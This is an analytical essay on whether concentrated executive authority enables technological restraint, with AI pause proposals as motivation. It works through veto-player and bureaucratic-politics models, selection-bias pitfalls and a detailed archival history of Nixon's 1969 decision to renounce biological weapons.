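# Top-down executive decisions as a source of technological restraint

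## What is being claimed about leaders and technological restraint?

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and keep only defensive research, such as work on immunisation. He used the first person in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969), saying "I have decided" and later "I have ordered".

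*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, which Bidgood and Revill (2026) wrote for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, places two later announcements alongside it: the halt to nuclear testing that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985, and President George H. W. Bush's cut to American short-range nuclear weapons in 1991.

People conclude from cases like these that a pause, meaning a temporary halt or delay in developing a technology, needs a person who can order it. They argue that committees do not stop promising technologies, because some member always wants to carry on, whereas a leader who needs nobody's agreement can stop one in an afternoon.

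Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this a practical question. US senator Bernie Sanders (2026) called on President Trump to negotiate a pause on advanced AI development with President Xi of China, citing as a precedent the nuclear arms agreement that Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated in the 1980s. Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, described a "surgical pause", in which the leading developers use their lead over rivals to do safety work, and noted that a single leading laboratory could in theory do this alone. Both proposals start with decisions by one or two people at the top, and could easily lead to the stronger claim that only such decisions would work.

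### The terms

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop, test, keep or deploy a technology that the decider could pursue. A government that abandons a missile project because its engineers cannot make the missile fly is not showing restraint, and neither is someone who never thought of the technology. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), lists the flying shuttle among history's long delays. It appeared in 1733, after some five thousand years of weaving, but nobody had decided against it. Maas reserves "restraint" for withholding a technology indefinitely. The wider definition used here is more useful for thinking about a pause, because a pause is meant to end.

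A moratorium is a declared halt, with or without a fixed term, that the decider can end. Gorbachev's was to run from 6 August 1985 to 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States also refrained from testing. A renunciation is a declared decision to give up a technology for good, such as the one Nixon announced. Whether a leader declares a moratorium or a renunciation is a poor guide to how long the halt will last, because governments can keep extending a moratorium and can go back on a renunciation.

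A unilateral initiative is a step of restraint that a state takes without first requiring its rival to match it. A matching step by the rival is called reciprocation. Bush was ready to make the 1991 cuts without expecting a Soviet response. Bidgood and Revill say such initiatives are fast and flexible because nobody has to negotiate a text first. They also note that the rival may ignore the step or dismiss it as propaganda, that there is usually no agreed way to verify it, and that a government that can act this quickly can also reverse itself quickly.

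A top-down executive decision is a choice by the head of a government or organisation that binds it without a vote of others. Nixon's announcement included one such decision, an order on biological weapons. In the same announcement, Nixon asked the Senate to consent to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the first use of chemical weapons in war. That was not a top-down decision, because an American president cannot ratify a treaty alone. A top-down decision can still follow advice. The National Security Council, the president's committee of senior security officials, had reviewed the whole subject, and Nixon had met congressional leaders that morning, but neither group could bind him by voting. The treaty that Sanders wants would be negotiated by two presidents, but it would not be a top-down executive decision, at least on the American side, because the Senate would have to consent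 to it.

"Unilateral" and "top-down" mean different things, though they are easily confused. A parliament that bans a technology without waiting for other countries acts unilaterally, even though no leader ordered the ban. If two heads of government agree by telephone to a joint halt, each has made a top-down decision, but neither has acted unilaterally.

### Two things people call "concentrated authority"

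Concentration can mean two separate things. Concentration within an actor is how few people inside one state or company must agree before it acts. Concentration across actors is how few rival states or companies can develop the technology.

A president who is unchecked at home can still have rivals abroad. In 1964 the Central Intelligence Agency reported, in a passage quoted by Bidgood and Revill, that any reasonably modern state, and even many less developed ones, would face few obstacles to acquiring some biological or chemical capability. Five years later Nixon could close the American biological weapons programme, but he could not close any other country's. In 1985 only a handful of states were testing nuclear weapons. Two of the best-known halts were therefore both ordered from the top, but far more states could have carried on with biological weapons than with nuclear testing.

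The reverse is also possible. Suppose only one company could build a certain machine, but it could stop only if its founders, board and main investor all agreed. Concentration would then be total across actors but low within the company.

The distinction matters in an argument for a pause because concentration within an actor affects whether anyone can order a pause and enforce it at home, while concentration across actors affects what that order achieves. Alexander supposes that the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and that China is two years behind, which makes the right length for a pause just under two years. That length depends on the distance to the nearest rival, and would be the same however much power the leading laboratory's chief executive had. The argument that a very long AI pause would need a world government is also about rivals, and would hold just as well if every government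 were an absolute monarchy.

It is also hard to tell from a leader's title how concentrated power is within an actor. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary, was unenthusiastic about some of the cuts Bush prepared in 1991, but Bush clearly meant to go ahead and officials understood that they could not refuse. In Moscow, by Bidgood and Revill's account, Gorbachev's side seriously considered responding by abolishing the entire Soviet nuclear bomber force. The defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, a former air force officer, rejected the idea and it went no further. This was a few weeks after a failed coup, and Gorbachev either could not override the minister or chose not to, although one would have expected a Soviet leader to be less constrained than an American president.

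### Four versions of the claim

Somebody who says that stopping a technology takes a strong leader could mean any of these:

1. Concentrated authority is *necessary*: without it, restraint does not happen.
2. It is *sufficient*: where a leader has it and wants to stop, the technology stops.
3. It makes restraint *more likely*, though restraint also happens without it and often fails to happen with it.
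4. It makes restraint *last*.

The words "and wants to stop" are a charitable addition to the sufficiency claim. Without them, the claim would be that every autocrat gives up dangerous technology, which nobody believes. The added words make it a claim about whether ministries, laboratories and armies obey a leader who wants to stop.

Arguments that an AI pause *requires* concentrated authority depend on a claim of necessity, which is the strongest version of the claim and the easiest to refute. One clear case of a legislature, a profession or an electorate stopping something it could have had would be enough. Refuting the weaker claim that such exceptions are rare would take several. Famous cases such as Nixon's give the necessity claim little support, because even a large number of them would show only that leaders can order halts, not whether anyone else can.

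One of the abandoned projects in Maas's Verfassungsblog essay counts against the slogan about committees. A committee ended OGAS, an early Soviet counterpart to the internet. A defender of the necessity claim could fairly answer that a committee in a one-party state is still quite a concentrated authority. But if small committees count as concentrated authority, the claim no longer supports the idea that a pause needs one person.

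The claim about likelihood is more modest but needs much more evidence, because it compares rates. Testing it requires knowing how often leaders with few checks stopped a technology, out of all the occasions when they could have, and the same rate for governments where many people must agree.

Assessing durability requires a different comparison, between how long halts last when leaders order them and when they come about in other ways. There is some reason to expect halts ordered by strong leaders to be shorter, since a successor with the same power can cancel them. Such leaders could still stop technologies more often.

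All four claims can be about either kind of concentration, which causes a good deal of confusion. The claim that concentrated authority is necessary, for example, might be true about the number of rivals but false about presidents.

### What would count as evidence

An account of any particular halt should start with who decided on it, which is not always the person who announced it. Bidgood and Revill conclude that Nixon accepted the National Security Council's conclusions. To the extent that is right, his power to overrule the council played little part in the result.

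The strength of the evidence also depends on who objected, because the authority to overrule people only makes a difference when someone disagrees. If everyone with a stake had already agreed to a halt, a committee would probably have made the same decision. A halt that a leader pushed through against the defence ministry is therefore much better evidence for the claim.

Nobody can observe what would have happened under another procedure, but historians can look for evidence. Where minutes or memoirs record the positions of the people present, historians can ask how they would have voted. They can also look at how a similar state with a different procedure handled the same technology. Neither method is conclusive, but either is better than assuming that the programme would have continued.

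Finally, the claim can be checked against what leaders with the same powers did in other cases. In his 1969 announcement, Nixon renounced biological weapons but promised only that the United States would not use chemical weapons first. He had the same legal powers over both, so the extent of his authority cannot explain why he gave up one and kept the other.

People who argue from famous halts tend to skip that last comparison. This leads to selection on the outcome, a well-known error in which people study only cases where restraint occurred and infer its causes from them. Barbara Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explained the problem with an example from economics. Scholars who wanted to know why some poor countries grew fast had mostly studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments tightly controlled workers and unions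 during their fastest growth, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries in general, including slow-growing ones, on a four-point scale of labour repression and compared the scores with growth per person from 1960 to 1982. The pattern disappeared in this larger sample, because many stagnant countries had repressed their workers just as hard. Repression accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in growth, and countries with more repression grew slightly more slowly on average.

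Geddes did not take this as proof that repression has no effect, since a comparison of two variables can miss one. But the five success stories were not evidence of an effect either.

Nixon, Gorbachev and Bush all had the power to order a halt, and all three used it. Leaders with the same power have also approved bombs, missiles and biological weapons programmes, but a list of halts omits those decisions.

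Geddes also found a less obvious version of the trap. If one looks only at East Asia, repression seems to account for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. But East Asian economies grew unusually fast, so choosing countries by region also selected for growth. Cases of restraint drawn only from two nuclear superpowers with a long history of arms control talks may have the same defect. Bidgood and Revill say that three American and Soviet examples limit how far anyone can generalise, and they offer their findings as hypotheses.

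The one exception to the rule against studying only the halts is a test of whether concentrated authority is *necessary*, because a single halt without it would refute the claim. The collection has to include obscure halts, however, and Maas's Verfassungsblog essay gives reasons to think that most collections do not. People remember weapons that were built much better than proposals that were not. Later observers also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, so they do not count the decision to abandon it as restraint.

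This probably skews the record towards leaders, because a president's televised renunciation is easier to notice than a funding committee's refusal, which may leave only a line in an archive. Maas's own survey lists six kinds of cause for long delays in technology, and top-down government policy, such as the 250-year ban on firearms under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, is only one of them. The others include bureaucratic infighting, local taste, and doubts about what the law allowed. For example, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

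Maas calls these candidate cases, and some would fail a strict definition of restraint, so "one in six" can't be read as a frequency. But there are many more candidates than the three examples usually given. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them. Nobody knows how many other technologies a minister or a company board considered and rejected without leaving a record.

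## Why might one leader stop what a committee would not?

Political scientists have proposed several reasons why one leader might stop something that a group would allow to continue. Most of their work is about budgets, executive orders and peace talks, so it needs some adapting to apply to technology.

### Fewer people who can refuse

The political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) argues that change gets harder as veto players become more numerous, as their views move further apart, and as each becomes more united internally. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) restates this using the "winset", the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the existing one. When the winset is small, no large change is possible.

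Suppose a weapons programme costs 60 million dollars a year, and everyone involved prefers whichever budget is closer to their own ideal. The president's ideal is 20 million, so a president who decides alone cuts the budget to 20. If the finance minister, whose ideal is 50, must also agree, the president can cut it only to 40, because the finance minister will accept only budgets between 40 and 60. If the defence minister, whose ideal is 70, also has a veto and will accept only an increase, the budget stays at 60 even though two of the three want to cut it.

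Extra veto players make no difference unless they disagree. A second minister whose ideal budget is 30 would, like the president, accept any budget below 60, and so would not obstruct a cut.

This is a good argument that vetoes can block a halt, but it supports the idea of a strong leader less than it seems to. Tsebelis says only that policy *may* change where there is a single veto player. A president with an ideal of 60 would leave the programme alone. A country can also have very few veto players without one person being in charge. Tsebelis counts one veto player each in Britain and Greece, and many in the United States and Italy, but Britain's single player is a governing party, which has a cabinet and hundreds of members of parliament.

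### Acting first

American presidents face many veto players when they want a new law, but they can sometimes change policy without legislation, by executive order or national security directive. As Moe and Howell (1999) describe in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, the new policy takes effect at once, and anyone who dislikes it has to get Congress to reverse it.

Congress would find it difficult to reverse a president's order to halt a technology. A bill to do so must get through subcommittees, committees and floor votes in both chambers, and the president's allies need to block it at only one of these points. If it passes, the president can veto it, and needs just over a third of one chamber to sustain the veto. Congress has overridden about 7 per cent of vetoes, according to a figure cited by Moe and Howell. A president can therefore keep a halt in force with much less support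 than the majorities in both chambers needed to legislate one.

The president's power still has limits. In Moe and Howell's model, an order that goes too far leads two-thirds majorities to overturn it, so a sensible president stops short of that point. They expect the boldest orders where legislators' home districts have little at stake, which happens more often in foreign policy. By that reasoning, a president could close a small secret laboratory more easily than cancel an aircraft with suppliers in dozens of districts.

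Speed and secrecy strengthen the president's position. Presidents can act, in Moe and Howell's words, "quickly, forcefully, and (if they like) with no advance notice". A surprise announcement denies contractors, military services and friendly legislators the time they need to organise a defence of a programme. But people who do not know about a decision cannot point out mistakes in it.

Moe and Howell proposed this theory before they had finished collecting data on presidential orders, and later studies have produced conflicting results. Acting alone may also be unpopular. *Unilateral Inaction* (Reeves and Rogowski, 2022) reports survey experiments on three policy areas in which Americans thought worse of presidents who used unilateral power than of presidents who accepted the status quo, even when they agreed with the president about the policy.

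### Agencies that defend their own programmes

Committees that decide on weapons usually include the people who run the weapons programmes. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that a government's policies come from the routines of large organisations and bargaining among political actors, and that it is a mistake to treat the government as one rational person. The account based on bargaining became known as the bureaucratic politics model.

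In this model, senior officials mostly argue for whatever helps their own department. E-International Relations' *Allison's Slow "Waltz" with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis* explains that a department loses influence and resources, and may become redundant, if its officials neglect its interests. The officials may sincerely believe they are serving the country. A halt would badly hurt the department that runs the programme, while the benefits would be spread over everybody else. A leader whose career does not depend on any one department can weigh the harm against the benefits more evenly, and can overrule the department.

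But if Allison is right, the president is also one of the people bargaining. A president needs the defence department's cooperation on many other matters, and overruling it puts that cooperation at risk. Gorbachev's failure to abolish the Soviet bomber force over the opposition of his defence minister, Shaposhnikov, is consistent with this. So although bureaucratic politics is a reason to want somebody above the agencies, it may sometimes prevent that person from overruling them.

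In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of Allison's three models of government and concluded that all of them needed substantial reformulation. But the claim that departments protect their own programmes does not depend on the rest of the model it comes from.

### The hawk whom voters trust

Nixon had been a fierce anti-communist for decades before opening relations with communist China in 1972. Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, explained why such a record might help. Voters know less than the government about whether a conciliatory policy is wise. When a dove proposes one, voters cannot tell whether circumstances call for it or the dove simply prefers conciliation. A hawk does not prefer conciliation, so the same proposal from a hawk is better evidence that circumstances call for it.

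A referendum game in Cukierman and Tommasi's 1995 working version shows how large the effect can be. The game is about left-wing and right-wing policies, but it also applies to arms. Suppose circumstances call for a halt with probability 0.2, a build-up with probability 0.2, and no change with probability 0.6. Leaders know which is true and voters do not. A dove proposes a halt both when circumstances call for one and when they call for no change, so voters calculate that a dove's proposed halt is warranted with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or one in four, and vote it down. A hawk proposes a halt only when circumstances call for one, so voters believe the hawk and approve the halt.

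The result depends on three conditions. The situation that calls for a halt must be fairly rare, with a probability below one third in this version of the game, because otherwise voters would believe the dove too. Leaders' biases must be strong enough to affect what they propose in ordinary times, but not so strong that they ignore clear evidence. The leader must also need the public's approval.

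That last condition matters most here because it limits the hawk's advantage to leaders whom voters can check. In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) compared the end of the Cold War with the peace between Egypt and Israel in the late 1970s, and concluded that a hawkish reputation helped Reagan and Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin because they had to win support at home. Gorbachev faced no real electoral check and could act on dovish preferences directly. On Goldfien's account, even a dictator who answers to a party or an army gains little from being a hawk, because party and army leaders tend to know enough about foreign affairs to judge the policy themselves. So the Nixon story may be a reason to prefer hawkish presidents in a democracy, but it isn't a reason to give presidents more power.

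Scholars also disagree about who the hawks were. Cukierman and Tommasi count the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, as a hawk who made peace, while Goldfien counts him as a dove. If scholars can choose the label after they know the outcome, they can call nearly any peacemaker a hawk. According to *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018), some studies find leaders acting against type and others find them doing what their ideology would suggest.

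Kreps and colleagues argue that a dovish president can make up for a lack of public trust by getting well-informed legislators to endorse an arms agreement. A committee with a few well-known hawks could presumably reassure the public in much the same way.

### What happens if nobody decides

The arguments about vetoes and agencies depend on the programme continuing unless somebody stops it. That is often the case, but the conclusion changes if the default is different.

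Suppose five people must decide whether to halt a programme, and each independently favours a halt with probability 0.3. If one of them is a leader who decides alone, the chance of a halt is 0.30. If all five must agree to a halt, the chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. If any one of them can halt the programme, it continues only when all five want it to, so the chance of a halt is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Under majority rule, a halt needs at least three supporters, and the chance is about 0.16.

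The second column of results repeats the calculation for people who each favour a halt with probability 0.7.

| Who can bring about a halt | Each favours it with probability 0.3 | Each favours it with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One leader alone | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| A majority of the five | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| All five, acting together | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| Any one of the five | 0.83 | 0.998 |

In the last two rows of the table, every member has a veto. If the programme continues by default, each member can veto a halt, whereas if it needs everyone's approval to continue, each member can veto the programme. With members who mostly oppose a halt, replacing a single leader with five members who each have a veto makes a halt over a hundred times less likely in the first case and nearly three times more likely in the second.

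Tsebelis makes the same point about budget deficits. He argues that having many veto players keeps deficits at their existing level, high in Italy and low in Switzerland, whereas many economists had argued that divided governments cause deficits. In a footnote, he adds that "default outcome" would be a more exact term than "status quo", although the two are usually the same.

Technologies that depend on public money can be different. Moe and Howell call Congress's power over spending its "trump card" against the president. A president can block a law if Congress does nothing, but needs Congress to act to get money. A programme that relies on yearly funding can therefore end because one chamber refuses to pay for it, as the American supersonic airliner did in 1971.

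The risk to the programme grows with each approval it needs. Suppose it needs five a year, and each has only a 5 per cent chance of being refused. If the decisions are independent, the programme has a 23 per cent chance of losing its funding in any one year and a 72 per cent chance over five years.

By law, a programme's funding lapses unless Congress renews it, but in practice a programme with a powerful patron continues unless somebody objects. Moe and Howell point out that Congress bundles thousands of items into large spending bills, in which members trade support for one another's projects. Such a programme tends to get its money every year, even if it could not win a vote on its own. Congress can still refuse every year, though, and it holds no such yearly vote on a technology that private investors pay for.

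Under majority rule, by contrast, the default has no effect when the number of voters is odd, because three votes out of five against continuing are the same as three votes for a halt. A majority is more likely than a single leader to call a halt only if each member is more likely than not to favour restraint. If the leader and each member have a 0.3 probability of favouring restraint, the leader halts more often than the majority. At 0.5 they halt equally often, and at 0.7 the majority halts more often. Someone who says that committees never stop anything must therefore mean either that the committee needs unanimity or that most of its members want to carry on. In the second case the obstacle is the members' views, which a leader drawn from the same group would probably share.

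The case for the leader is stronger if the leader's opinion differs from the committee's, as the argument about agencies implies. Suppose four of the five agencies each favour a halt with probability 0.7, but the fifth runs the programme and favours a halt with probability 0.05. If all five must agree, the chance of a halt is about 0.01. A leader who favours a halt with probability 0.7 would stop the programme far more often, but a majority vote would stop it almost as often as the leader, with probability 0.66. Either a leader or a majority vote can override one self-interested agency, because neither gives that agency a veto.

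The table also assumes that the leader makes a decision, but most programmes are never brought to a president. Suppose a leader who favours a halt with probability 0.3 reviews only one programme in ten. The chance that a programme is halted falls to 0.03 if it continues without a decision. If it lapses without one, the chance that it ends rises to 0.93.

### Shared opinions and hand-picked committees

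The members of a real committee read the same briefings and talk to each other, so their opinions are correlated. If all five always thought alike, every rule would give the same result as a single leader, 0.30 or 0.70.

It is more realistic to assume that committee members' opinions are partly shared. If five members hold the same opinion half the time and decide independently the other half, and each favours a halt with probability 0.3, the chance that all five favour one is 0.15, compared with 0.002 if they always decide independently. The chance that at least one favours a halt falls from 0.83 to 0.57, and the chance that a majority does is 0.23. The gap between leader and committee is much smaller when opinions are shared. After a frightening accident that persuades nearly everyone, a committee might stop a technology about as readily as a leader would. The gap is larger when members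 represent opposed interests, as the heads of rival departments often do.

Leaders also choose many of the people who are supposed to check them. Suppose a leader favours a halt with probability 0.3 and appoints four colleagues, each of whom agrees with the leader nine times out of ten. A majority vote of the five then gives a halt with probability 0.30, the same to two decimal places as if the leader decided alone. Requiring unanimity lowers the probability to 0.20, because even loyal colleagues sometimes veto a halt the leader wants.

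Moe and Howell describe this kind of selection at the Supreme Court, where presidents can screen candidates for a broad view of presidential power. Screening doesn't always work, because a president cannot make a judge keep to earlier opinions. President Eisenhower came to regret appointing Earl Warren, who ruled differently than expected. Still, a vote by a hand-picked council is weak evidence that the decision was collective.

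### Leaders who want to go faster

Nearly everything that helps a leader stop a technology also helps them accelerate one. In the budget example, a president with sole control who wanted to spend 90 million would raise spending by half. Presidents can announce a new weapon as suddenly as they can cancel one. The agency they overrule may also be the one urging caution. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 after a committee of scientific advisers had recommended against it.

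In Cukierman and Tommasi's game, voters trust a dove who proposes a build-up for the same reason they trust a hawk who proposes a halt. So a leader known for worrying about a technology might be the best person to persuade the public that it must go ahead.

When nobody has started developing a technology, many vetoes favour restraint because the default is no programme. If five people each independently want to start one with probability 0.3, a leader who decides alone starts it with probability 0.3, but the probability falls to about 0.002 if all five must agree. Concentrated authority makes it easier both to end an existing programme and to begin a new one.

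An American president is somewhat freer to stop a publicly funded technology than to begin an expensive one, because a halt usually needs no new funds, while a large new programme does. Moe and Howell expect presidents to avoid launching such a programme by order, because the cost would attract Congress's attention. Presidents can instead start small, using money the executive branch already has and asking for more once the programme has supporters. A leader who also controls the budget does not face this difference.

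## Did Nixon end the American biological weapons programme on his own?

Nixon gave the order to end the biological weapons programme in 1969, but his defence secretary had asked for the review that led to it, and nearly every agency had already recommended it. Historians can follow the process closely because the government has released most of the papers. Mauroni (2014) reprinted the minutes of the main meetings and many of the related memoranda in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*. The papers also show, however, that in a second decision, in February 1970, Nixon banned toxins (poisons that living organisms make) more completely than the Defense Department, his science adviser and his national security adviser had recommended.

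### The programme in 1969

The Army developed biological weapons at Fort Detrick in Maryland and produced them at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), put the cost of agents and delivery systems at $7 million a year. About four fifths of the programme was research, development and testing. Some of the tests involved people, including vaccinated soldiers in Utah who had volunteered and over whom Army scientists blew a mist containing the microbe that causes Q fever.

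The stockpile was small, and Wheeler measured it in pounds rather than tons. The inventory the Pentagon drew up for destruction in 1970 included 220 pounds of anthrax (Wampler, 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs at lower-level meetings, said the country had no militarily significant quantity of lethal agents. It did have an agent meant to disable people without killing them, probably the bacteria that cause brucellosis. Victims would develop a high fever within two to four days and stay ill for a week or more, so the military thought the agent might be useful before an amphibious landing on an island. Vannoy admitted it would kill some people, possibly including children, the old and the sick.

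Nixon's decision counts as restraint because the programme he ended had not failed. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by the writer Ed Regis, describes the programme as having "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort". Wheeler estimated that Pine Bluff could begin production within 30 days.

The chemical weapons programme was much larger than the biological one and mattered more to the military. The United States kept stocks of lethal chemicals at home, in West Germany and on the Japanese island of Okinawa, and its forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Officials grouped chemical and biological warfare together as "CBW", and much of the argument in 1969 was about whether to treat them separately.

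### How the review began

In 1967 Lyndon Johnson's administration considered changing its policy on chemical weapons, then dropped the idea. Several departments exchanged memoranda on chemical and biological warfare during Johnson's presidency, and more than 5,000 scientists signed a petition against such weapons. But when Nixon took office there was still, in the words of the National Security Council's staff, "no comprehensive or coherent national policy". Johnson had the same authority over these weapons as Nixon, so a change in presidential powers cannot explain why the programme ended in 1969 rather than 1967.

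Public anger had grown in the meantime. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah after a nerve agent test, and in 1969 nerve agent injured American soldiers on Okinawa. Mauroni lists these accidents, the use of tear gas in Vietnam, and efforts at the United Nations to outlaw chemical and biological weapons as the causes of the review, which he calls "largely political, not pragmatic". Both accidents and the tear gas involved chemicals, so the biological programme was drawing criticism mainly for things the chemical programme had done.

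Congress was already acting to restrict the chemical and biological weapons programmes. Senator Thomas McIntyre of New Hampshire proposed an amendment to the yearly military procurement bill, and Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, had his staff help rewrite it. The final version barred funding for open-air tests of lethal agents in the United States, and for transporting those agents, unless the government declared that national security required it and notified Congress. It also barred funding for buying any delivery system designed specifically for chemical or biological agents. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) dates the law to 19 November 1969, six days before Nixon's announcement.

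Laird had asked for a review months earlier. On 30 April 1969 he wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that he was increasingly worried about the structure of the two programmes, the policy behind them and how the public saw them. Kissinger agreed and advised Nixon to order a study, which Nixon did on 28 May in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). The State Department's guide to the official documents, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, quotes Laird's written reminder to an assistant secretary: "As you know I requested this study and I'm most interested in it".

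Laird's support for ending the biological programme may fit the theory of bureaucratic politics, which predicts that a defence secretary will protect the department's weapons. His department also ran the larger chemical programme, which he thought was at risk because of public hostility to germ weapons. Giving up the smaller programme to save the larger one could therefore have been a way to defend the department.

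### How the choice became one against the Joint Chiefs

The President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists, had studied the subject and recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, buy no more material for it and destroy the stockpile. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, sent Kissinger these findings on 22 October and said he agreed with them.

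The Pentagon had more trouble reaching a view. It produced two contradictory papers, and its contribution was so late that Kissinger moved the deadline for the whole study from 5 September to 5 October. In their own memorandum on 17 October, the Joint Chiefs called for vigorous research and development to maintain both offensive and defensive capabilities, and opposed any promise not to use such weapons first.

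On 15 August, before the study was finished, Laird, the defence secretary, halted production of biological agents on his own authority. Some production for research seems to have continued, because Vannoy said at the end of October that Pine Bluff was spending about 5 million dollars a year on it. But Laird had stopped production for the arsenal more than three months before the president renounced the weapons.

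On 30 October Kissinger chaired a meeting of officials from the departments to discuss the draft study, which divided the subject into 11 issues. He regrouped them under three headings: biological weapons, chemical weapons, and the Geneva Protocol with tear gas and herbicides. On biological weapons, he offered the options of keeping a full capability, keeping only agents that disable, or doing only research. This arrangement made it easy to see who disagreed with whom, unlike the original list.

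Kissinger then pressed Vannoy on what the weapons were for. They would be slow in retaliation, because the victims of an attack would take time to fall ill, and so would the enemy after a counterattack. Ronald Spiers of the State Department could imagine the United States using them first in some circumstances, but thought it would also be using nuclear weapons by then. Kissinger asked why it would then need germs. Vannoy answered that a president might want a different degree of destruction, and that a strict nuclear arms agreement could leave the United States facing a Soviet biological capability it could not match.

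Vannoy's answers did not persuade the other agencies, but his second argument affected the outcome. He said researchers needed offensive weapons to test defences against, so purely defensive research would be pointless. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, thought one could draw a line by excluding engineering development, the work needed to turn an agent into a weapon that factories could produce quickly. Spiers saw a consensus for keeping only research, including as much offensive work as defence required.

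When Kissinger briefed Nixon on 17 November, he had reduced the biological question to four options and recommended the most restrictive, which allowed only research for defence and to guard against technological surprise. He reported that every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported it. He also told Nixon to treat the full study as background and read only the talking points and the short paper on issues for decision. This gave Kissinger considerable influence over how the president saw the choice, but it probably did not decide the result, since Laird, the State Department and the science advisers had all reached the same view without his summary.

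### The meeting of 18 November

The National Security Council met for an hour and three quarters in the Cabinet Room the next day. Nixon began by calling the subject difficult and unpleasant, and said they had little real knowledge of it.

Wheeler argued that the United States should keep its stockpile of biological weapons and the option to produce more. He said the weapons cost little and might deter an attack, and that it would be a catastrophe if an enemy used them and the United States could not respond in kind. He also warned that nobody could verify what other countries had, a reasonable worry given the size of the secret programme the Soviet Union went on to build.

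DuBridge replied that the agents might take two weeks to act, that retaliation might then take another two weeks, and that nobody knew how the resulting epidemics would spread. Philip Farley, deputy director of the arms control agency, was happy to limit the programme to research. Nixon asked whether a British proposal for a treaty against biological weapons would allow defensive research. William Rogers, the secretary of state, thought it could.

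Wheeler then gave way. "We don't feel as strongly about BW as about CW," he said, meaning biological and chemical weapons, and he asked only for a minimal defensive research programme. Laird, who had not yet spoken, called for renouncing biological warfare while continuing immunisation and research. Rogers remarked that there was not really much disagreement.

According to the minutes, nobody present was defending biological weapons by the end of the meeting, so Nixon did not overrule anyone. The group did not vote, and Kissinger suggested that the president reflect for a day. Most of Nixon's recorded comments concern the need to separate chemical from biological weapons, the handling of tear gas, and publicity, though the minutes are condensed and may leave out things he said.

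Wheeler never explained on the record why he gave way so easily. He knew that the president could overrule him and that every other agency was against him. But he had also secured what he cared about most, the lethal chemical weapons. Kissinger had already recommended keeping them, including the stocks in Germany, and nobody at the meeting proposed giving them up. There is no sign of an explicit bargain, but this concession to the military makes the decision a weaker example of a leader defeating the military than Nixon's announcement might suggest.

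The final order renounced biological weapons but also accommodated the military's interests. Under *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (NSDM 35, 1969), Laird was to recommend how to dispose of the biological stocks. Scientists doing defensive research could still study "those offensive aspects" of biological agents that they needed to understand to defend against them, which met much of Vannoy's objection. The United States would keep chemical weapons to deter and retaliate, and its promise not to use them first would not cover tear gas or herbicides.

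Later accounts sometimes overstate the decision's scope. Wampler writes that Nixon ended the offensive chemical programme too, but NSDM 35 contradicts this. Wampler also places the announcement at Fort Detrick, whereas the Nixon Library's *November 25, 1969* lists photographs of Nixon making it in the Roosevelt Room of the White House.

### Why Nixon agreed

Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, so historians have to infer Nixon's motives from his public statement, the advice he accepted and what people around him wrote at the time.

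In public, Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including the risk of global epidemics. His advisers had put more weight on how little the weapons would add. Kissinger's briefing paper said that nuclear weapons already deterred a strategic attack with lethal germs, and that disabling agents were mainly useful for striking first, which could lead to escalation.

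Mauroni finds the point about nuclear weapons insufficient. He asks whether the United States would automatically escalate to a nuclear attack if an enemy used germs against American troops, because it had no way to respond in kind. This is a fair objection to relying on nuclear weapons alone, but it is weaker against the actual decision, because the United States also kept conventional forces and chemical weapons. DuBridge told the council that he would rather respond with chemical weapons than nuclear ones.

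One reason to give up biological weapons was to protect the chemical ones. "People who are against biological warfare also go against chemical warfare," Laird told the council, and he thought the country needed chemical weapons for deterrence. Nixon agreed that they should separate the two, and NSDM 35 abolished the term "CBW" inside the government. Nixon also wanted to keep tear gas while sending the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. "We need tear gas and will use it," he told the council. Renouncing biological weapons made it easier to present the overall policy as a peace initiative while American troops went on using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

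Nixon also cared a good deal about how the decision would look. He told the council he wanted a positive statement presenting it as an example of the right leadership. On the evening of the announcement he telephoned H. R. Haldeman, his chief of staff, to arrange a staff meeting about the administration's recent achievements. Haldeman wrote in his diary that Nixon wanted Kissinger to say that Johnson could not have achieved them, because Johnson lacked the confidence of the people and of world leaders. He expected this to give the White House's liberals "something to think about".

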